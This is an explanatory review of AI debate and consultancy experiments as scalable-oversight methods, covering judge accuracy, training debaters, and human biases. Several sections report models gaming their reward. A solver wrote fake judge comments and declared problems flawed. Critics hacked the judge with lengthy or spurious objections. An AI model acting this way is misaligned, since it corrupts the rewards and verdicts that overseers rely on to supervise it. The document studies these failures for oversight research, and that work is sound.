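| 10% | 22% |

When the consultant is mostly honest, this undiscerning judge does better than the model judges did with debates. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that researchers should therefore let the consultant choose its side and train it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to defend, even a model with bad intentions will learn to choose the correct answer. Roger gave a 70 percent chance that this would beat debate on QuALITY.

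In one example, the judge understands only Spanish, and the models don't know this. If few of the quotations are in Spanish, the judge of a debate mostly has to guess. But a consultant who wants to be believed will always defend the correct answer, in case the judge can check. Users can then rely on the consultant's choice of answer even when the judge has learned nothing from the argument.

A researcher who worked on the debate experiments replied that the 50–50 split was deliberate. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a judge can reach 90 percent accuracy by always agreeing with it, which provides no supervision. Starting from 50 percent makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from the procedure. The researcher added that debaters could also be allowed to choose their answers, so the fair comparison was between open consultancy and a similarly open form of debate. Another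 commenter doubted that the truth is always easier to defend without an opponent. A judge might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational just as plausible as an argument that it is irrational, and be able to choose only after seeing both together.

Researchers have since compared debate with stronger alternatives, such as double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer from consultants who trained without an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) found that models trained to debate still led to more accurate verdicts, so hearing both sides did not explain all of the benefit.

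Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure of how much a procedure rewards honesty. They take the logarithm of the probability the judge gives a model's answer when the model is telling the truth, and subtract the same figure for when it is lying. If the judge gives the truthful model's answer a probability of 80 percent and the lying model's answer 60 percent, the score is about 0.29. Debate scored higher than every alternative they tried, and consultancy scored lower than letting the judge decide alone. But the test was small, with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, and the judge could see the problems.

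Open consultancy was also hard to improve on in a study with human judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Roger recommended training the model to be convincing, which Recchia and colleagues had not done, so the open consultancy in their study was a weak form.

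## Do debates between models help a judge who sees the same material?

In a visible-evidence setting, the judge has the same problem and material as the debaters, so the debaters can help only by reasoning better than the judge, for instance by pointing out a mistake that the judge read but missed. When the judge has not read the material, such as a story, debaters can also help by quoting it. People who supervise very capable models would often see the same material as the models, but experiments have supported debate less consistently in this setting than when the judge lacks the material.

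### Nine sets of questions

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested both settings in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three collections, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Five of these six had text-only questions on subjects such as school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and common misconceptions, and the sixth included images.

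Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models each served as judge. On the five text-only question sets where no passage was hidden from the judge, the results depended on which model was judging.

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
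| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The researchers thought that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its result is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are better evidence, and debate helped those models a little or not at all.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but ordinary consultancy is easy to beat, so the researchers also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84 percent of the written questions, but judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted somewhat fewer correct answers but caught many more mistakes. On the questions without a hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally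 accurate with or without an opponent, and the weaker judges were less accurate with one.

Two judges can be equally accurate without being equally useful for training. Suppose a model gives 84 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. One judge accepts all 100, so it is right 84 times. Another accepts 76 of the correct answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so it is also right 84 times. The first judge's verdicts are useless for training because every answer earns the same reward. The second judge's verdicts at least reward correct answers more often than wrong ones.

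The researchers tried several ways to make debates more useful. Neither adding rounds nor picking the most persuasive of four drafts made a significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either had no effect or made the judge less accurate, possibly because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. The researchers also suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates.

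### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported clearer gains with newer models and harder problems. They used 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

One model proposed a solution. A copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and the two then exchanged further arguments. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

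Elasky and colleagues did not use plain accuracy as their main measure, because a judge that accepts everything can look good when most solutions are correct. They used a score called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. For correct solutions, the calculation is:

F1 = 2 × correct solutions accepted ÷ (all solutions accepted + all correct solutions)

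F1 for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, using the number rejected, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60 percent. Its F1 is 120 ÷ 160, or 0.75, for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Score after consultancy | Score after debate |
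|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised the score by 0.14 to 0.16 for the first three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 0.07 when the researchers removed the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through a test independently. Without those instructions, the judge did better than before after consultancies and about the same as before after debates.

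Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 18 percent of all consultancies but only 8 percent of all debates, and it very rarely rejected a correct one in either. Rejecting wrong solutions is valuable in training, where the judge's verdicts become rewards.

The extra text in a debate does not seem to explain the gain. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, which defended its own solution. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one's score fell by 5.6 points.

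### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

The first condition is stricter than it may seem. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, but that alone did not make it a useful critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than its judge working alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better than its judge, so the judges had little or nothing to gain by relying on them.

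To study the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review a selection of the judges' verdicts. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge had done its own checking in 91 to 100 percent of the correct verdicts it gave after debates. The figure was 53 percent for the smaller Qwen judge and 31 percent for the gpt-oss judge. Without a critic, these two judges had checked more often, in 67 and 82 percent of cases respectively, so they seem to have relied on the critic's opinion in place of some of their own checking.

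One programming problem shows how a critic can help. It involves trees, which are diagrams where points branch downwards from a single point at the top. Each point's size is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including itself. Given a number of points and a total, the program must build a tree whose sizes add up to that total, or report that none exists. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, from one point of size 3 with two points of size 1 below it. But the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3.

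Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge tested the program on the examples in the problem and one other easy case, then accepted it. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the minimum was wrong. The judge then tried a new case with three points and a total of 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

In another problem, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when it should have printed 1. The critic identified this input but wrongly said that the program printed 0. The gpt-oss judge then drew up a table in which the program treated 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence. According to Laughlin and Ellis, a correct member can persuade a group only if the others can recognise a correct solution, which this judge could not do even when the critic pointed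 out the input that caused the error.

The evidence for the second condition is less clear than these examples suggest. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suspected that much of the benefit came from judges simply accepting a good critic's opinion. The larger Qwen judge identified 87.5 percent of the relevant cases when the critic was right and 46.6 percent when the critic was wrong. But critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, and the judge would probably have done worse on those anyway. The critic and judge also came from the same or closely related model families, so they may share blind spots.

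Elasky and colleagues warned that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. It was also too small to rule out a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points in the two pairs that showed none.

### One critique, or a better judge

According to Irving and colleagues' theory, debaters may need many exchanges to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. In these experiments, one critique was enough. For the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges of full debates 94 to 99 percent of the time. A good counterexample may already be narrow enough for the judge to check. A developer who only wants a verdict could therefore save money by leaving out the later rounds.

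A stronger judge also reduced the benefit of debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen judge with a model as able as the debaters, the judge's score after consultancies rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score after debates stayed at about 0.84, so the advantage of debate shrank from 14 points to 3. The critic had told the weaker judge roughly what a stronger one could work out alone. Overseers of the most capable models would have no stronger judge available, so a critic might help them more, but only if they could check its claims.

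The researchers later added competition mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debates and 0.682 after consultancies, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that effect.

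One commenter objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that accepts and rejects about equally often, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 percentage points for the three pairs that had first shown a benefit. In mathematics, the two significant gains were 2.5 and 5 points.

The commenter also pointed out that a critic who is free to agree is not really an opponent. This is a fair criticism of the format as a test of debate. The experiments show that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but not what happens when the critic is determined to win.

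### Wider gaps in ability

A judge might be able to oversee a slightly stronger model but not a much stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimated how fast oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows, by giving models chess-style ratings for general ability and for four kinds of oversight. In debates on questions about common misconceptions, judges with higher general ratings were more accurate, but the debaters' ratings made little difference.

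The researchers then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees one stronger still. The gap in strength is smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each work 80 percent of the time, both will work only 64 percent of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success for a chain with the best number of steps when the strongest model is rated 400 points above the first overseer. A chess player with that advantage would be expected to win about ten games out of eleven.

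| Oversight task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden fault that a model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-playing game | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is less than two percentage points above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. It appears far higher than the rates for the other games, but guessing almost never wins those. As the gap in ability grows, debate's success rate approaches 50 percent and success in the other games generally falls further. These estimates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of prompted models. None of the models had been trained to debate or to judge.

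### Training models to win

People also practise debating, but developers can put a model through many thousands of debates before one judge who never learns, which nobody can do with a person. This creates a new danger, because a model trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to do more of what the judge wrongly approves of. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns higher rewards without doing the intended task better. They call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors.

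*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the first good evidence that training debaters to win could help judges. A small Llama model debated copies of itself about stories that the judge had not read. It wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to produce the ones that raised the judge's confidence in that side. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after this training. Training a model as a consultant, with no opponent, did not improve their accuracy. As in other hidden-evidence experiments, better quotations may explain part of the gain.

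Two years later, Kenton and colleagues trained a model without hiding anything from the judge. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which did not change during training. The two roles split a fixed reward according to the judge's verdict on the final answer, so one could gain only at the other's expense.

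The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training. For comparison, the researchers trained the model as a solver alone, with the judge reading only its solutions. They also trained a version with the true answers, to show how well the model could do with perfect supervision.

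| What determined the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading the solution and the critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the solver-only version and the version trained on true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers admitted that their statistics overstated the certainty of this difference because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They considered it more important that the solver kept its accuracy as training went on.

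### What the solver learned without an opponent

Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60 percent almost all did. It also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

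Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer in debates. This matters because a developer with no answer key would see the rewards rise even after accuracy had peaked, and would not know when to stop.

The opponent may not account for the whole effect. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training might have delayed the solver's tricks as well as its progress.

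Another experiment gives better evidence that the exchange of arguments itself helps. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. The judge stayed more reliable with a critique than without one, and more reliable still when the solver could reply to the critique. With that reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a single critique. Further argument can help a weak judge during training, although it made no difference to verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

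The rewards also influenced the solver more than its instructions did. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, it did so at first and sometimes revealed the instruction, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training it solved the problems normally, because correct solutions were easier to defend. The researchers called this a fairly mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to change than one only following a prompt.

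### Critics that hacked the judge

The critic had an incentive to mislead the judge too. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned rewards only when the judge rejected the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded. It sometimes identified steps that the solver had skipped, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

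Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a determined defence lawyer, who makes the best case whether or not the client is guilty. Users would see only the solver's first answer, so a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the solver learns to be right. But the critics did not behave like good lawyers, because they used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for errors they called catastrophic and irrefutable.

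In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The critic could also adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver had to prepare for any attack. Accuracy then collapsed. When nearly every solution loses, correct and wrong ones earn almost the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

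The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but it had fewer words with which to wear the judge down. But some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that training on debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

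This judge may also be hard for honest critics to persuade. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic and rewarded it using the true answers. The critic learned well when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but it improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

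### Why two training experiments differed

Around the same time, another team trained a Qwen model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In one version, the critic first said that a solution appeared correct, then condemned it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

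The solver could still improve because training depends on differences in reward. If a judge accepts 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but the solver is still three times as likely to win with a correct solution as with a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to how hard the problems were for each model. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so the other team limited how long it could reason to leave room for improvement. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find and may learn to invent some instead. At Google, the solver got many problems wrong, so honest criticism could win more often.

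The other team blamed the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. But the critic in Google's main experiment had the same two advantages, so those advantages can't explain why the results differed. The limit on the critic's length may matter more. Without that limit, Google's critics also hacked the judge, so the two experiments disagree less than they seem to.

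It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. A third team imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques added little. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in early tests that using an untrained critic worked no better than using none. Selection can only find tricks that a model already uses occasionally, while long training can teach it new ones. A solver that keeps learning new tricks may need a critic that keeps learning too.

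### Tasks with answer keys

All the tasks in these experiments have answer keys: programs are run against tests, grids are compared with the correct grid, and mathematics problems have known final answers. Researchers need an answer key to discover that a judge has become less reliable. But tasks like these may also make judging easier, because a critic can often point to something definite, such as an input that makes a program fail. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder on subjective tasks to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

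Errors in an answer key can make debate look harmful. In an earlier experiment on a collection of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90 percent of the programs that failed their tests after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the tasks and found problems in 57 percent of them. One task was to list the dates in a period, including both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January there are ten days, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them.

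A correct final answer can also hide bad reasoning. Elasky and colleagues describe a mathematics debate in which the critic approved a solution without checking the step it depended on. The final answer happened to be right, so the debate counted as a success when graded against the answer key.

For tasks that have no answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest assessing the results with a more powerful model that is kept out of the training. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge closer to the stronger model's opinion, but it would not reveal mistakes that the stronger model also makes.

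## What happens when the judge already holds a view or can be swayed by style?

Most of the judges described so far had little reason to favour either answer before the debate began, for example when the question was why a fictional spy sold some guns. In public disputes, judges often have an opinion already, and speakers win some of them over by sounding expert or talking longest. Researchers have recently tested AI debate under conditions closer to these, using questions that still have known correct answers.

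### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether 121 claims about COVID-19 were true. One was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. Experts had supplied the correct answers by checking the claims against journal articles. The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

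Either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, or one copy defended an assigned answer as a consultant. Judges could ask questions but not read the sources. The models had both reliable articles and misinformation, so a model defending a false claim had something to cite. But in the experiments with stories, every verified quotation came from a text that both sides accepted.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultancy |
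|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but the groups responded differently to consultants. When a consultant attacked a correct answer, 39.5 percent of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9 percent of sceptics. The sceptics may have been warier of a lone adviser.

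The experiment was a weak test of whether debate can overcome a firm belief, because the two groups started out almost equally accurate. Someone who distrusts masks, for example, may readily believe that cloth masks work badly. The judges' confidence in their first answers is more informative. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5 percent of those with low confidence but only 33.3 percent of those with high confidence.

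The choice of judges may also have favoured debate. The 51 debate judges had all judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues picked them because they engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They were more practised than the consultancy judges and probably more careful.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 184 claims about climate change, using only models as judges. Consultants who defended wrong answers sharply reduced the models' accuracy, while debates left it more stable. About 80 percent of the claims were true, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by accepting every claim. No human climate sceptics took part, so the results do not show how they would respond.

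### Ten technologies few people know

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people hold weaker beliefs. Their experiment covered ten technologies and discoveries, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes and the question about supersonic aircraft. They analysed answers from 507 people.

Judges first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then answered a specific question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered the question again. The researchers wanted about half of the judges to hold the wrong general belief, so they randomly removed judges from whichever group was too large. They also wrote each wrong answer to fit the wrong general belief, as in the question about American policy.

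This design explains the judges' low starting accuracy. In the main debate group, the 47 people with the correct general belief answered 61.7 percent of the specific questions correctly, and the 45 with the wrong belief answered 20 percent. Together they scored 41.3 percent, worse than guessing. That figure depends on the mix of judges and the tempting wrong answers, so it does not measure how much the public knows about technology.

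| What the judges did | Correct general belief | Wrong general belief | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Read a debate on the same question | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 50.6% → 58.4% |

After reading a debate on the same question, 19 people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it, a significant improvement (p = 0.028). Consultancy, in which people heard only one side, did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68.

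The evidence that debate improved people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy. The consultancy group started 10 points higher, partly because 60 percent of its members held the correct general belief. The two groups finished at 57.6 and 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 92 and 80 people.

### Does the lesson carry over?

Someone who reads that airlines flew supersonic aircraft should do better on other questions about those aircraft. To test this, Carro and colleagues had a third group read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same technology. For example, after reading the debate about American policy, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

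Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question and 58.4 percent on the second. The second score was not significantly better than guessing, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 67 percent. Some of the rise could also be because the second question was easier.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to other questions, because this group's final score was almost the same as that of the people who answered the question they had read about. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the experiment is too small to show whether people learned something general or only which answer to give to one question.

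### Models as judges

The same debates had mixed effects on weaker models. The table shows how well six of them did when the researchers gave them no particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

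Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant. Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain from a debate. The human judges had more to learn, which may be why debate helped them. Carro and colleagues think debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, and less well when it has to change what they already believe.

To study models with wrong beliefs, the researchers instructed them to hold one general belief or the other. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 91 to 93 percent when it had the correct belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent when it had the wrong one. These changes were too small to be significant, but they resemble the biased assimilation of the students who read about the death penalty. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead moved away from the wrong belief, rising from 4 to 20 percent.

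Telling a model to hold a view is a poor substitute for using a judge who believes it. The researchers told each model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. The results may therefore show which of the two instructions influenced a model more.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

A judge with no opinion about the question may still have an opinion about the model. People who supervise a very capable system will expect it to be right, and may then look for reasons to agree with it. This is an example of confirmation bias, the general tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief.

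In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants answered questions about medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model they talked to was usually right. On average, they gave its answer a probability of 53 percent before the conversation and 81 percent afterwards. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though not as far as when it was right.

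Participants were 71 percent accurate, but would have been 75 percent accurate if they had always accepted the model's answer. Those who first read arguments for both answers were less willing to follow the model, but their accuracy of 73 percent was not significantly different from the others' 69 percent. When a model is right three times out of four, a judge who doubts all its answers equally will, on average, reject three correct answers for every wrong one.

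In a second study, people checked the model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer did worse. The successful participants may have just answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy will help less as models become able to answer every question their supervisors can.

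### Detective stories and debating tricks

Judges may also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this with four short detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). In one, a school's star quarterback disappears. His mother says she came home and found his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the lunch is in his locker at school. She lied, and has locked him in a room at home to stop him from playing. One model argued that she was responsible, and the other argued that the boy had staged his own disappearance.

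The 369 judges had not read the stories. Each judged one debate of six speeches, in which the models could interpret the facts differently but not invent any. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring uses the first information the judge hears to influence how the judge sees everything after it.
- Verbosity makes the speeches longer.
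- Fallacies are faulty arguments, such as claiming that one event caused another because it came first.
- Jargon is technical or legal language that adds no information.

Each technique appeared equally often on the side accusing the true culprit and on the side accusing an innocent person. On average, using a technique moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (p = 0.002), with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points.

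This figure comes from a single test of all four techniques together:

log-odds of choosing the first speaker = α + βX

X is 1 if the first speaker used a technique, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. α allows for any advantage the first speaker already had, and β measures the effect of the techniques. In the raw percentages, judges chose the first speaker 67 percent of the time when that speaker used a technique and 50 percent of the time when the second speaker did. Moving the technique from the second speaker to the first therefore raised the first speaker's share by about 17 points, and roughly half of that is the effect of giving it to one speaker.

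| Technique | Estimated shift | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. Only about 75 people saw each one, roughly a quarter of those who saw any technique, so each estimate is about twice as uncertain as the estimate for all four combined. A technique would have needed to move verdicts by 11 or 12 points for its effect to be significant. The four estimates are similar, but they are too uncertain to show that the techniques work equally well.

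The verbosity result may partly reflect content, because the longer speeches also contained an extra reason. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side with the technique and moved none away, so the 8.6 points describe techniques chosen because they seemed to work. Training a debater to win would also select for such techniques, and the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to exploit weaknesses in their judge without being told to.

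### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, only 30 percent of the people who had seen a manipulated debate could say which side had used a technique. Those who could had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the technique made people discount the argument. Alternatively, people may have been more inclined to call an argument biased because they had just rejected it.

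Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when that accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but they never swapped the order within a story. With only four stories, the first speakers may have had the stronger cases. Carro's experiment avoided this problem by showing the arguments in both orders.

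These figures also imply that judges were right only about half the time overall. The stories were difficult because the researchers paired the culprit with the innocent person whom earlier readers had suspected most. Even when two equally capable models debate and both keep to the facts, people can still do little better than guessing.

Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Asking judges to check the physical evidence might help, but nobody has tested that in these debates. It would help less in a dispute without physical evidence like the lunch in the locker.

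### Voting or talking it over

Combining the verdicts of several judges might correct for the mistakes of one. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met, and took the majority verdict in each group. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best final result for human judges.

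Voting magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have. The table shows how often a majority of three judges would be right if their errors were independent.

| Each judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 78% |

If a debate raises individual accuracy from 40 to 60 percent, the majority's accuracy will rise from 35 to 65 percent. The groups in Carro's experiment gained 19 points while their individual members gained only 13, partly because voting had lowered the groups' starting accuracy.

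Other participants discussed the debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak. The share with the right answer went from 63.0 percent before the discussion to 62.2 percent after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two models. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, but the increase was not significant.

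Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from discussion either, and requiring them to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The researchers gave two members of each panel one general belief and the third the opposite one. Most of the loss came from panels where the majority had the correct belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 93 to 82 percent, as the lone model with the wrong belief sometimes talked the other two out of the right answer.

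More often, the lone model yielded to the majority. When a panel had to agree, 54 percent of models in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5 percent of those in the majority. When consensus was optional, models in the minority were at least as likely to abandon a correct answer as a wrong one.

### How this compares with human groups

Much of this fits what psychologists have found about groups. Discussion helps people solve the marriage puzzle because someone with the right answer can prove it. The judges of a debate about nuclear fusion can't prove which side is right. They have all read the same arguments, so they have no private facts to share, unlike the members of a hidden-profile group. On questions like these, people tend to follow the majority, as the models did.

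The results also fit the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, where the improvement came from averaging the answers of several groups that had not spoken to each other. A developer with nine judges might therefore get better results by keeping them apart, or dividing them into separate groups, than by putting them all in one group.

Social influence can also help. Carro and colleagues cite 2019 work by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola, who found that social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised.

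### Mistakes that judges share

Voting works only if judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 10 percent of claims. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 2.8 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time, and adding more judges like them would not help.

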